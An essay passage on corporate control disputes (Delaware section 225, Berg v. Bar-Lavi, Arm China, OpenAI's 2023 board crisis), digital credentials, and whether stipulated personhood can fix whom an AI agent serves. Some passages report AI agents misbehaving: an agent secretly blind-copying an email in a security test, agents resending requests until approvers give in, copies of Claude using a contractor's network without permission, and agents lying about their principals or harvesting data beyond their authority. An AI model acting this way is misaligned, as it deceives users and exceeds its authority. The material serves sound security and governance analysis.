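Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, recommends that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one to see where the AI fails. Alder could do this on a small scale by giving its agent copies of real purchasing messages for a few months, but no power to spend money. It could compare the agent's choices with those of its human buyers, and occasionally include a forged resolution to see whether the agent asks the corporate secretary about it.

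## How control of a company is proved and disputed

Asking the corporate secretary about a suspicious resolution works only if the secretary is honest and everyone agrees who the secretary is. In a fight for control of a company, both conditions may fail. Each side produces documents, and the business has to keep running until a court decides between them.

### Records of who holds office

A company's own records are usually the best evidence of who runs it. Minutes record what a board decided at a meeting, and a written consent records a decision made without one. Directors' consents must be unanimous, but under the Delaware Code, stockholders generally need only the votes they would need at a fully attended meeting. The owner of 60 percent of Alder could therefore remove all three directors by signing one page and delivering it to the company. The other stockholders would be entitled to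 prompt notice only after the removal.

A signed page has no effect if the signer doesn't own the shares. Delaware law treats the stock ledger, the company's list of stockholders and their shares, as the only evidence of who may vote at a stockholders' meeting.

Most outsiders can't see these records. Stockholders can inspect minutes if they have a proper purpose, but the same law gives no such right to a bank or a supplier. Outsiders often ask instead for an officer's certificate, in which the corporate secretary confirms that a copy of a resolution is genuine and states who holds which office. This is convenient when control is undisputed, but in a dispute each side may have its own secretary to sign certificates.

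Public registers vary in the information they provide. Delaware corporations file a report each year that names the directors and the officer who signs it. The report can be months out of date and may not name the finance chief. Britain's Companies House publishes a list of each company's directors. A register can show what a company has filed, but the filing may rest on an invalid vote.

A Chinese company has a registered "legal representative" who can act in its name, and it authenticates documents with an official seal, or chop. Someone who keeps the seal after losing office can cause serious trouble.

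### A case under section 225

When two people claim the same office in a Delaware corporation, section 225 of the state's General Corporation Law lets the Court of Chancery decide between them. Any stockholder or director can sue, and the law firm Fox Rothschild notes that this includes people who merely claim to be directors. An officer can sue only if their own office is in dispute. Neither Alder's steel supplier nor its purchasing agent could sue.

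The court decides whether an election, appointment, removal or resignation was valid, and who is entitled to the office. It can make the company produce its records, and it can order an election if it finds that no valid one took place. It doesn't decide who would run the company better, and it normally leaves accusations of misconduct for a separate case. It considers who owns the stock only when the right to an office depends on the answer.

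Section 225 cases can go to trial within 90 days of the complaint, or sooner if necessary (McNally, 2017, *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case*). That is still a long time for a business to go without anyone clearly in charge, so the Delaware Court of Chancery "frequently, if not routinely" issues a status quo order while the case is pending (*Numoda Corporation v. Numoda Technologies, Inc*, 2014).

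According to a 1994 decision quoted in a court filing on Docket Alarm, the court customarily leaves the current directors in control but bars them from making deals outside the ordinary course of business until it rules. Under such an order, Alder's managers could keep buying steel but couldn't sell the warehouse.

A standstill order may still allow unusual decisions. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Provides Guidelines On Stantdstill Orders* describes a 2013 decision that favored letting either side take an extraordinary step after giving the other seven days' notice. In a dispute over CCSB, a company that owned a bank, the Delaware Court of Chancery used a stricter version that required unanimous board approval or court approval if anyone objected during the notice period.

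Freezing a company's affairs during a lawsuit can cost money. Morris James (2024) reports a case in which an order stopped a company from transferring some shares. Their price might have fallen before the case ended, so the court made the plaintiff post a bond to cover the other side's possible losses. But letting a claimant act without restrictions is risky too. In *Isaac Soleimani v. Andre Hakkak* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery recognized that a company could suffer irreparable harm if its manager did something out of the ordinary and then turned out not to be the proper manager.

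A deadlock needs a different remedy, because nobody disputes who the directors are. If the directors are so divided that the business faces irreparable injury, and the stockholders can't end the division, a stockholder can ask the court to appoint a custodian to run the company. Alder's purchasing agent would then answer to the custodian.

### Berg v. Bar-Lavi

Tracki, Inc. is a Delaware company that sells small tracking devices. Ami Shafrir Berg helped set it up in February 2019 and ran its marketing on Amazon. For years everyone involved, including Berg, described Tracki as a subsidiary of Vestigo, an Israeli company co-founded by Shai Bar Lavi. Then the two men fell out, and Vestigo gave notice that Berg would lose access to Tracki's systems on September 3, 2025.

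On August 20, Berg drew up two written consents. In the first, as Tracki's sole stockholder, he removed Bar Lavi and the company's secretary, Saul Bienenfeld, from the board and elected himself the only director. In the second he made himself president, treasurer and secretary. Five days later he sued under section 225 to have the removals confirmed.

Berg based his claim to the stock on a consent and a stock ledger dated February 8, 2019, which gave him all 200 of Tracki's shares. He testified that Bar Lavi had sent him these documents over Skype and that they had agreed to keep his ownership secret. He said he had misplaced the memory card that held the documents and found it years later in an old suitcase.

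In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Ami Shafrir Berg v. Shai Bar-Lavi and Saul Bienenfeld* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that both documents were fabricated. A forensic expert had noticed that some words in the consent, including the whole paragraph that gave Berg the shares, were darker than the rest and in a different font. Everything else matched a consent that Bienenfeld had written in July 2020, 17 months after the supposed date of Berg's. The file's creation date supported Berg's story, but the expert demonstrated how easily someone could change that date.

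The other side's records were not much better. Bienenfeld had backdated the July 2020 consent to February 2019 to satisfy an audit. In it, he issued Vestigo 1,500 shares, although Tracki was allowed to issue only 200. When Amazon asked for Tracki's bylaws in 2021, he produced some with a form service and backdated those too. One set provided for three directors, and another listed Bar Lavi as the only director. Amazon often rejected the bylaws, so Bienenfeld wrote more. An AI agent that asked Tracki's secretary for proof of control might have received an official-looking document every time.

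Even a genuine consent from 2019 would not have helped Berg, because Tracki had no board to issue shares. Its certificate of incorporation named no directors, and nobody ever held the organizational meeting that should have elected them. The defendants wanted the court to declare that the old arrangements still stood, but Will refused because "there is no lawful board to recognize." She ruled only that Berg did not own or control Tracki. She also ordered him to pay the defendants' legal fees, but reduced the amount by half because the defendants had backdated documents and Bienenfeld had sworn to false statements.

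The result is awkward for the argument from the corporation because the law could identify Tracki as a legal person, but seven years after its creation the court could not name anyone entitled to run it. Tracki had nevertheless operated smoothly because the people serving it worked with whoever had always been in charge, and this was enough until those in charge quarreled.

### Arm China

Berg had documents but not control. In China, by contrast, the chip company Arm faced a chief executive who kept control of the company after losing the board's support.

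Arm owned 49 percent of Arm China, and investors led by the Chinese fund Hopu owned the rest. On June 4, 2020, Arm China's board voted to remove its chairman and chief executive, Allen Wu, whom Arm and Hopu accused of hiding conflicts of interest. Caixin's *U.K. Chipmaker Arm in Boardroom Battle Over China Venture Control* (2020) reports that Arm announced the decision and Arm China replied within hours that Wu was still in charge. Wu argued that the meeting was called improperly. Someone close to the board said that a law firm had supervised the meeting and that the vote was valid.

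Wu was still the registered legal representative and held the company seal, which he could use to block a change in the registration. The new leaders therefore had to change the registration to take control of the company, but they could not change it without already having that control.

Wu stayed for nearly two years. The Wire China reports that Arm China could not make major business changes during the standoff. Goh and Lee (2022) report that Arm also had trouble auditing the unit's finances, which it needed to do before listing its own shares.

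Shenzhen authorities ended the deadlock in April 2022 by registering Liu Renchen as the new legal representative and issuing a new seal and business license. Arm (2022) announced that Arm China's board had unanimously appointed Liu and Eric Chen as co-chief executives. Wu's seal had given him power because officials and businesses recognized it, so he lost much of that power when the government recognized another one.

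The public evidence that week about who ran Arm China was contradictory. The company's official WeChat account carried a letter backing Wu, said to be from more than 430 staff. Che's *SoftBank wins key corporate battle in China by ousting defiant CEO* reports that the company's account on Weibo, another social network, declared itself the "sole official channel." Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On* describes one email from the company announcing the appointments and another from Wu denying that the board had met. The business registration listed Liu, while a commercial database still listed Wu.

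An AI agent that ranked messages by channel would have had two official channels to obey. Checking the government's register directly would have worked better, but for the previous two years the register had listed the man the board had voted to dismiss.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The company's announcement gave outsiders very clear evidence of who held office. It described the board as the governing body for all of OpenAI's activities, named the four remaining directors, and said that Mira Murati was interim chief executive, effective immediately (OpenAI, 2023).

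But the board couldn't enforce its decision. It had announced that Greg Brockman would give up the chair and keep his job, but he quit in protest. Murati moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023), and employees protested too. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified in 2026 that he signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed, CBS News reports. The decision to rehire Altman and Brockman came on November 21, and a new board took over.

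The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed these events. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders, or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns.

An AI agent working at OpenAI the weekend after the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 should have treated the dismissal as effective, however many of its users wanted him back. Employees can refuse to work for a chief executive they dislike, which may persuade the board to change its mind, but they can't appoint one themselves. The agent would still have had reason to be careful with the interim chief executive's orders, because a five-year contract signed on those orders would have bound the company long after the interim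 chief executive was replaced. When an officer's position looks unstable, an agent can reasonably ask whether a large commitment could wait a few days.

### Digital credentials

A signed digital credential is much harder to alter than a scanned resolution. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual design. An issuer signs a claim about somebody, the holder keeps it in a digital wallet, and a verifier checks the signature. A shared registry, often a blockchain, shows whether the issuer has revoked the credential. Changing one word makes the signature invalid, so a check would have exposed Berg's edits to Bienenfeld's consent, or the invented minutes that fooled the Wall Street Journal's AI shopkeepers.

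Companies can already obtain a verifiable legal entity identifier, or vLEI, which applies this design to companies. Banks already use 20-character codes called legal entity identifiers to tell companies apart. A vLEI credential can link a person to a company and to a role in it. If Alder's finance chief had one, the purchasing agent could check the signature on an order instead of trusting a display name.

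The European Business Wallet, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would let companies identify themselves, sign documents and share official credentials across the European Union. The work for AI agents is at an earlier stage. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in early 2026 on how existing identity and authorization standards might apply to them.

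Ramil and colleagues propose an identity for AI agents that combines a fingerprint of the model, a record of how it behaves, a cryptographic key and a time-limited delegation of power. A steel supplier could use this identity to check that it was dealing with Alder's real purchasing agent. But the delegation has to lead back to a responsible human, which suits a personal assistant better than a company's agent. If the finance chief personally delegated the power, the agent's authority would be in doubt as soon as the finance chief changed jobs. Alder would want the delegation to come from the company, with the finance chief signing on its behalf.

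| Proof | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| vLEI role credential | An issuer has linked this person to this office | That the vote behind the appointment was valid |
| European Business Wallet, as proposed | A document came from the company's wallet | That the person using the wallet was entitled to do so |
| Agent credential | Which agent is acting, and who delegated power to it | That the delegator had that power |
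| Approval of a specific action | Someone with the right device approved this action | That they still held office |

Every credential also depends on how quickly the issuer learns of a change. If Alder's board dismissed its chief executive at nine and the issuer revoked the credential at noon, the chief executive could sign valid-looking orders for three hours. If the dismissal were disputed, the issuer would have to pick a side or wait, as the registrar in Shenzhen did.

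### Approval of a specific action

Another safeguard is to have a person approve each risky action separately. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that this protects the user only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly what the system then does. European payment rules already work this way, since the code a customer enters must be tied to the amount and the payee.

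Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that the agent can't reach. It displays the actual action on the user's phone, a passkey on the phone signs it, and the gateway carries out only that action. In one test, a user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly blind-copied another address. All 15 AI models acting as approvers approved the email when they saw the agent's description of it and refused when they saw the gateway's.

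On a larger set of attacks, the gateway's display raised the share the models caught from 30 to 98 percent. The models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that looked similar, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The gateway was weaker against an agent that kept sending requests until someone gave in. This tactic worked about half the time on a simulated human approver, and the experiments included no real people.

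At Alder, a signed approval could prove that the finance chief's phone was used to approve a payment of $180,000 to a particular supplier's account. That would stop a compromised agent from switching the account number, but a finance chief whom the board had dismissed that morning could still approve payments if they still had the phone.

### Two chief executives at Alder

On Saturday, someone who claims to own 60 percent of Alder signs a consent removing two of its directors, Boyd and Cole. They reply that this person sold the shares last year. On Sunday they outvote the third director, Ames, to dismiss the chief executive, Park, and appoint Quinn. Quinn is now chief executive unless the consent took effect on Saturday, in which case Boyd and Cole had no votes on Sunday and Park still holds the job.

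On Monday, Park tells the purchasing agent to place a $400,000 steel order. Quinn tells it to cancel that order and sign a three-year contract with another supplier. A chief executive would have the power to make either decision, and Park and Quinn each attach documents.

The purchasing agent can check whether the signer's name is in the stock ledger and whether anyone delivered the consent to Alder's office or its secretary. Emailing the agent a copy doesn't count as delivery unless Alder has designated that system to receive consents. But the two sides may disagree about the ledger itself, and the agent can't settle that dispute as a court could.

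Suppose Alder has enough steel for ten working days, and an idle workshop costs it $15,000 per working day.

| Option | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Obey Park or Quinn | No delay | If the agent chooses wrongly, Alder may be stuck with $400,000 of steel or a three-year contract |
| Freeze all purchases | No unauthorized orders | About $810,000 in idle time by a trial 90 days later |
| Continue routine purchases | The workshop stays open | Somebody may pass off a disputed purchase as routine |
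| Leave disputed purchases to the court | Someone with the power to decide does so | Months of delay, and perhaps a higher price for steel |

A 90-day freeze would cover about 64 working days. The steel lasts for ten of them, so the workshop would stand idle for about 54 days, at a cost of $15,000 a day. The court might also take a while to rule after the trial. In Berg's case, it took more than three months. A policy of freezing everything would also let anyone shut Alder down by forging a consent.

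Obeying one claimant makes sense only when the other's claim is plainly hopeless, for instance because the supposed consent names the wrong company. Neither claim is plainly hopeless here, so the agent would be guessing who controls the company.

The agent's best course is to combine the last two options. The finance chief's power to spend up to $250,000 comes from a board resolution that predates the dispute and neither side challenges, so the agent can keep buying the usual steel on the finance chief's orders without knowing who the chief executive is. It should compare those orders with last year's, in case the finance chief favors Quinn and starts buying from Quinn's supplier in $200,000 installments. If Park or Quinn tries to dismiss the finance chief, that dismissal is also in dispute, and the agent should not act on it until the matter is settled.

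The agent should put both the $400,000 order and the three-year contract on hold. In *MPAC*, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) propose a similar approach for AI agents that serve different principals and work on the same files or plans. If nobody settles a conflict in time, their protocol blocks changes to the disputed part and lets the remaining work continue. In systems with only one principal, they think the principal can always settle a conflict. Alder is a single principal, but it can't settle this one because the conflict is about who may speak for it.

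If Park and Quinn both approve an order, the agent can normally place it without waiting for a judge, because one of them is presumably the chief executive. That reasoning would fail if a court found that neither was, as it might at a company with records like Tracki's, but a properly elected board could still ratify the purchase.

The agent can't start a section 225 case, so it should tell both claimants and all three directors what it has put on hold and what the delay is likely to cost. Any of them could then go to court. If the court issues a status quo order, the agent should follow it only after a human has confirmed it with the court, since a court order is no harder to forge than a set of minutes. If the order required seven days' notice, Park could give notice of the steel purchase on Monday, and the agent could buy the steel the following Monday if Quinn had not objected.

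Alder should prepare for a dispute over control while everyone still agrees who is in charge. The board could list the purchases that count as routine and name an outside law firm for the agent to contact if two people claim the same office. It should also block changes to the agent's developer message during a dispute unless both sides consent. Otherwise Quinn could gain control of the purchasing agent by persuading one engineer to delete Park's name.

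## Whether stipulated personhood is enough for AI principals

Park and Quinn both accept that the purchasing agent works for Alder, and their fight is only about who may speak for Alder. This is some evidence for the argument from the corporation, according to which a rule can settle who an agent's principal is without any theory of identity.

### The case for sufficiency

Nobody seems to have published the whole case that stipulation is enough, so this is a reconstruction, starting with practice. Alder's lawyer might agree with Gierke that companies are real persons, while its finance chief agrees with Bainbridge that only people do things. They could work together for twenty years without needing to know each other's views.

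*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) makes a broader claim that would support this. It argues that the concerns behind AI alignment are closely related to, and sometimes the same as, concerns the law has dealt with for centuries, and that AI systems can learn the law's solutions from statutes and cases. Those solutions would presumably include the rules on who acts for a company.

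However, the success of a practice doesn't prove that there is nothing more to know about it. Sailors used compasses for centuries before anyone could explain how they worked. Anyone who argues that stipulated personhood is enough also needs a reason to think that a company's identity involves no similar hidden fact.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a club that meets regularly for several years and then stops. Later, some of its members form a club with the same name and the same rules. Have they revived the old club or started a new one just like it? If the old club had a rule about how members could reconvene it, that rule would settle the question. But suppose there is no such rule, no law applies, and the members would have no answer. Parfit concludes that "this is the same club" is then neither true nor false. Yet anyone who knows how the members met and what rules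 they followed knows everything there is to know. Parfit calls such a question empty. The members can still decide to answer it, but they would only be choosing how to describe events they already understand.

A company differs from the club mainly because it has many more rules. When Alder divided under Texas law, its plan allocated the property and debts, so an agent that knew the plan had no further fact to discover about which new company was "really" Alder.

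Some questions about clubs are not empty. If two clubs with the same rules exist at the same time, Parfit thinks it is a real question whether you and I belong to the same one. Likewise, if another firm is also called Alder Tools, the purchasing agent can't just decide which one it serves, but it can find out from a contract or a register.

*Personal Identity and Rationality* (Parfit 1982) describes two traditions. On the Complex View, a person's survival just consists in various continuities, which can hold to a greater or lesser degree. The Simple View denies this. But both traditions would agree that a nation's survival consists in continuities of population, territory, culture and politics, and that someone who knows about these has nothing left to learn about whether the nation has survived. If companies are like nations in this respect, both sides can accept that rules settle a company's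 identity, whichever side is right about human beings.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) come close to such a view in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems, and see no use in looking for an essence behind it. A person in this sense needs an address, meaning a stable way for others to identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. Corporations get theirs from registration, designated agents and headquarters. Because a ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay for harm, without requiring anyone to believe that the ship is conscious.

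Leibo and colleagues mainly ask which AI systems to treat as persons, though, not whom an AI system should serve. The reconstruction adds the step from their view to a conclusion about principals.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes three conditions that any AI person must meet: agency, self-awareness and a theory of mind, the ability to understand what others think and want. A shelf company meets none of them. But Ward accepts that the law can treat corporations as persons, and a legal person can be a principal. Being a principal therefore seems to require less than being a person in Ward's sense.

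### The humans behind the company

Corporate authority always leads back to human beings. Arbel and colleagues explain that to find out what a corporation has done, one asks whom the shareholders elected, whom the directors hired and whom the managers engaged. A critic could object that each "whom" assumes an answer to the question that stipulation was supposed to avoid. Suppose Alder's board appointed its finance chief in March. If nobody can explain what makes somebody in November the same person, the company's rules rely on an answer they don't provide.

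But people can recognize an officeholder without knowing what personal identity consists in. The theories disagree mostly about unusual cases, many of them imaginary. Parfit points out that in real life, personal identity nearly always coincides with psychological continuity on any plausible view. The finance chief who comes to work on Monday has the same body and memories as on Friday and, if there are souls, presumably the same soul.

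Companies can also deal with unusual cases, because they can fill an office by vote. Suppose the finance chief travels by teletransporter, which destroys the traveler's body and builds an exact copy out of new matter. Alder's directors could appoint whoever stepped out of the machine, even if they disagreed about whether the traveler had survived, and the copy would have authority to spend up to $250,000. If the machine made two copies, the directors could appoint one of them. Their vote wouldn't determine which copy owned the finance chief's house, but the purchasing agent doesn't need to know who owns the house.

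Outside such stories, the reply relies on the fact that nobody can copy a human being, but AI systems are easy to copy.

### When the officeholder is an AI

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story in which a user asks Claude to fix slow home internet. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult AI models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Nobody can establish which AI was responsible, or even how many AI agents there were.

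They distinguish thin identification, which connects each AI action to a human principal, from thick identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can influence the systems directly. They think the law needs both, because even a careful owner can't foresee or monitor everything an AI agent does.

Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, applies stipulation to the agent's side of the relationship. A human owns the A-corp, and an AI manager receives a secret digital key. The manager can give other AI systems tokens with narrower powers, such as permission to inspect network settings or to spend up to $100. Anything an AI system does with a valid credential counts as the A-corp's act, so nobody has to determine whether the system that signs a contract is the same one that negotiated it.

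An A-corp would also have fewer defenses against liability than Alder. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals trying to escape liability typically argue that the supposed agent was never their agent, or that the agent exceeded its authority. An A-corp couldn't make the second argument about one of its AI systems, because the law wouldn't treat the system as an agent separate from the A-corp.

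The drawback of this certainty is that the AI manager has no legal recourse if it gives broad powers to a system that misuses them. A thief who stole the key could presumably also act for the A-corp, at least until somebody revoked it. Corporate law distinguishes between holding an office and holding the company's seal, so Arm could insist that Allen Wu was no longer Arm China's chief executive while he still had the seal. Under a rule based only on possession of a key, Wu would have been entitled to stay in charge.

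Stipulation is also not enough for thick identification. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a society that blames Anna whenever either twin behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as a unit and punish both. The right boundary depends on what the twins care about, and a legislature that declared them one person wouldn't make Betty care whether Anna is fined.

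Arbel and colleagues rely on the AI managers' incentives, as well as the law, to make the legal boundary match the AI systems' goals. Suppose one copy of Claude wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the first copy holds the key, it might let the second compare taxi prices but not buy tickets. AI managers might plausibly be this careful, but nobody can check because A-corps don't exist yet.

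*Against Coercion* (2026) instead bases the identity of digital agents on their psychology, proposing that an agent persists through a stable set of core characteristics that change slowly, if at all. The two approaches could lead to different conclusions if Alder installed a new AI model in its purchasing agent. If the new model had a very different character, it might be a new agent under the psychological approach, but an A-corp's registration would continue. Alder's suppliers would prefer to rely on the registration so that the agent's debts survive the change. Alder's engineers should still pay attention to the psychology, because the new model may handle authority differently.

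A principal doesn't need thick identity in the same way as an agent, which the law may have to deter. The purchasing agent needs to know that it serves Alder and what Alder wants, but it doesn't have to deter the company.

### A line through a human life

If a company has no welfare of its own, dividing it can't hurt it. The division may hurt creditors or employees, but the law can protect them separately. A human, though, may have a stake in where the law draws the line between one person and another.

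Parfit illustrates the difference in *The Unimportance of Identity*. For legal purposes, we might decide that an audio system is still the same one if its new components cost less than half its original price. We might also decide that a person continues to exist as long as surgeons replace less than half of their body. Parfit calls these "mere decisions." But when he considers an unfamiliar creature that wriggles after what seems to be an injury, he finds it incredible that the choice between calling it unconscious and calling it in great pain could be merely verbal.

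These examples suggest an objection to stipulation, although Parfit doesn't make it. Suppose an AI agent has managed a woman's savings for thirty years, and she now has severe dementia. A new law declares that anyone who has lost half their memories is a new legal person, and that the old person's property goes to the heirs. The agent now has a clear rule about whom to serve, but the woman is still there, frightened and hungry, with no money.

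Part of the reply comes from Parfit, who thinks that questions about a person's survival can be as empty as questions about the club. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines surgeons replacing his cells, and the more they replace, the more the person who wakes up resembles Greta Garbo. That person is Parfit if they replace nothing and clearly isn't if they replace everything. He thinks there is no answer in some of the cases between, so a line drawn there wouldn't miss any hidden fact. But he adds that because the line is arbitrary, "it cannot justify any claim about what matters." It would be irrational to regard an operation just short of the line as ordinary survival and one just beyond it as death.

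A stipulated line can allocate powers, but it can't justify neglecting anyone it excludes. The law draws fairly arbitrary lines through human lives. In many places, teenagers gain the power to make binding contracts when they turn 18, though they have hardly changed since the day before. This is acceptable partly because the law protects them from harm both before and after their birthday. The dementia law would be cruel because its line would take that protection away. A better law would appoint a guardian to instruct the AI agent, which would keep serving the woman.

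People who reject Parfit's view have more reason to worry, because if personal identity is a further fact beyond bodily and mental continuity, a legislature could define identity wrongly and give one living person's savings to another. This objection makes it risky to extend the argument from companies to human principals, but it has much less force when the principal is Alder.

Even a legal person with no feelings can matter to people. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Leibo and colleagues explain that the law recognizes the river as an indivisible whole and an ancestor of the local Māori, without claiming that it is conscious. If a later government split the river into two legal persons, it might wrong the local Māori even if it couldn't wrong the river.

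### Courts, registers and liability

Calling something a person achieves little by itself. Suppose five people in a chat group announced that they were now one person called Alder. An AI agent could follow the group's instructions, but a supplier couldn't sue the group under that name, and no register would list who spoke for it. According to this objection, corporate personhood works mainly because of the institutions behind it.

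Parfit argues that if one fact just consists in certain others, only those other facts can matter in themselves. The philosopher Mark Johnston disagrees, arguing that the lower-level facts can matter because of the higher-level fact they make up. Mergers might seem to support Johnston. A filed merger certificate is only a piece of paper, but it matters because it makes one company the successor to another's debts. Parfit could answer that what matters is how courts, banks and suppliers will behave after the filing. On either view, the certificate would be useless if everyone ignored it.

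Someone who thinks stipulation is enough can accept all this, because the institutions don't need a theory of identity either. A judge can decide who owns Alder's shares without knowing what a company is. Delaware companies already have such institutions, and people can build similar ones for AI agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points to proposed extensions of OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols many websites use to let people sign in with an account from another site. The extensions would formally link a principal to its AI agent in a way others could audit.

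Accountability is harder to establish than authority, because identifying a principal doesn't make it liable. *Superintelligence and Law* describes a founder who staffs a company with AI agents, one of which writes glowing forecasts for investors. If the forecasts are misleading, it may be unclear whether anyone has committed fraud. The AI agent is not a legal person, and it may be difficult to hold the founder liable for what the agent did autonomously.

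*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey, describes a proposal to give AI agents legal duties without making them persons. The agents would be "legal actors" that refuse illegal orders, even from their principals. Alder's agent would have its own duty not to falsify a customs form for the finance chief. But if it broke that duty, anyone it harmed would still need to find a person or company able to pay compensation.

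Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victim has nobody to sue. They suggest making the system itself a legal person for this purpose, so that a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software as it would a ship. Stipulating personhood would give the victim a defendant, but it would help only if a court could reach the money.

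The survey also reports a suggestion to identify an AI agent's principal as whoever is involved in its actions, supervises them and can directly control them. This test is a sensible way to decide who should pay when something goes wrong, since that person may have been able to prevent it. But it is a poor way to decide whom the agent should obey, because a dismissed chief executive who kept the passwords might well pass it.

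### Orders and interests

An AI agent can obey the right people and still not benefit its principal. *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes two goals that researchers often discuss together. An AI system with "personal intent alignment" follows its designated principal's instructions or does what that person wants now. One with value alignment has values close enough to humans' that people would be content to let it act independently. Rules about who speaks for Alder help an agent meet the first goal, but they don't help it judge whether hand tools have a future.

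Alder's legal survival is also a poor measure of what is good for it. An AI agent whose only goal was to keep the company in existence could sell the warehouse, dismiss the staff and still meet that goal by paying Delaware's annual fees.

The best reply is that companies don't normally leave their agents to decide what is good for the company. Alder's board decides that, within limits set by law, and the purchasing agent can usually rely on its decision. Founders can even stipulate part of a company's purpose by filing a certificate, as they do when they set up a public benefit corporation, though nobody can set a human being's purpose that way.

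For a human principal, it is much less clear whose judgment should prevail. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* discusses Parfit's view that we can't in practice evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation is made at a particular moment. It also notes that the philosopher James Griffin criticized simply adding up a person's well-being over the years. If a saver wants to retire early when she is thirty but wants to keep working when she is fifty, the AI agent can't resolve the disagreement by finding a neutral moment from which to judge. At Alder, the present board's view prevails over its predecessors' because the law gives the present board the power to decide.

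This works only as long as the board is trustworthy. If the directors profit from the supplier that overcharges Alder, the purchasing agent, like the company's lawyer, needs some idea of what is good for Alder that doesn't come from the directors.

### Speed and scale

Corporate law developed for people who can phone a colleague when something looks odd. If two people each claim to run a company, the trial may take place 90 days after one of them sues. An AI agent placing an order every minute would place 129,600 orders in that time.

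Small wrongs may also add up. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI agent that collects training data for its model's provider while working for someone else, which would exceed the authority its principal gave it. If Alder's agent copied every supplier's price list for this purpose, no single copy might be worth a lawsuit, but there could be thousands of copies, and the same model might be doing this at many other companies.

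Checks on authority can be fast too. Arbel and colleagues explain that a bank considering a loan to a company today looks it up in a state register, contacts the managers, and may ask for notarized documents or a board resolution. They propose a national registry of every A-corp's public keys, so that software could check a credential in milliseconds. The registry could also record limits, such as permission to spend up to $10,000 on one kind of asset until a certain date. A transaction outside those limits would fail, like a card payment over the cardholder's limit. Web browsers already verify websites' identities in a similar way billions of times a day.

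An ordinary company could also use such a registry, but the registry couldn't record all of the company's authority. Alder's chief executive, for example, may have implied authority to approve large orders because of an unwritten practice. To make that authority checkable in milliseconds, Alder would have to replace it with an explicit limit and give up some flexibility.

The registry also wouldn't settle a dispute over control. If Park and Quinn each claimed to have authorized the latest entry, checking the registry would be quick, but the result would still be disputed.

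Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary adoption would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no chance to check its credentials beforehand. Some AI agents may lie about whom they work for, and some of the people who deal with them, such as money launderers, would rather not know. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect governments will eventually have to require AI agents that deal with the public to act through registered A-corps. Businesses would have to check the agents' credentials, much as banks have to identify their customers.

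### Authority, accountability and the principal's good

The claim that stipulated personhood is enough could be about whom an AI agent should obey, whom others can hold accountable for what the agent does, or what is good for its principal. The table lists what each side would have to claim.

| Stipulation is enough for | Someone who agrees must hold that | Someone who disagrees must hold that |
|---|---|---|
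| Authority | Rules and records can show who speaks for the principal, without a theory of identity | In some realistic case, an agent with clear rules and honest records couldn't tell whom to obey until somebody settled a question about identity |
| Accountability | Rules can assign responsibility for harm to someone whom a court can reach | Some harms would go uncompensated, or penalties would miss whatever had caused them |
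| The principal's good | Whatever the authorized people decide is good for the principal | The principal has interests that those people can misjudge or betray |

Authority leaves the least room for disagreement. Alder's board could resolve the case of the teletransported finance chief by voting, so that case is a weaker counterexample than it looked. An AI officeholder may be a better one, since a board could authorize "the purchasing agent" on Friday and find forty copies of it on Monday. Even then, the board could decide which copies may spend money and give them credentials. A theory of identity wouldn't have helped Tracki, which had no one entitled to run it and needed a valid election of directors.

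Leibo and colleagues and Arbel and colleagues think that legal status can do a lot for accountability without an answer to the metaphysical questions, but neither group relies on status alone. Leibo and colleagues want courts to be able to seize an AI system's assets, and Arbel and colleagues want identifiable human owners and a public registry. The story of Anna and Betty also partly supports the other side, because it shows that a penalty can fall on the right legal person and still fail to deter the wrongdoer.

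The claim about the principal's good is the least plausible. Taken literally, it implies that the overpriced steel is good for Alder because the directors approved it. None of these writers defends that claim, and the argument from the corporation doesn't depend on it, since step 5 is only about who the principal is.
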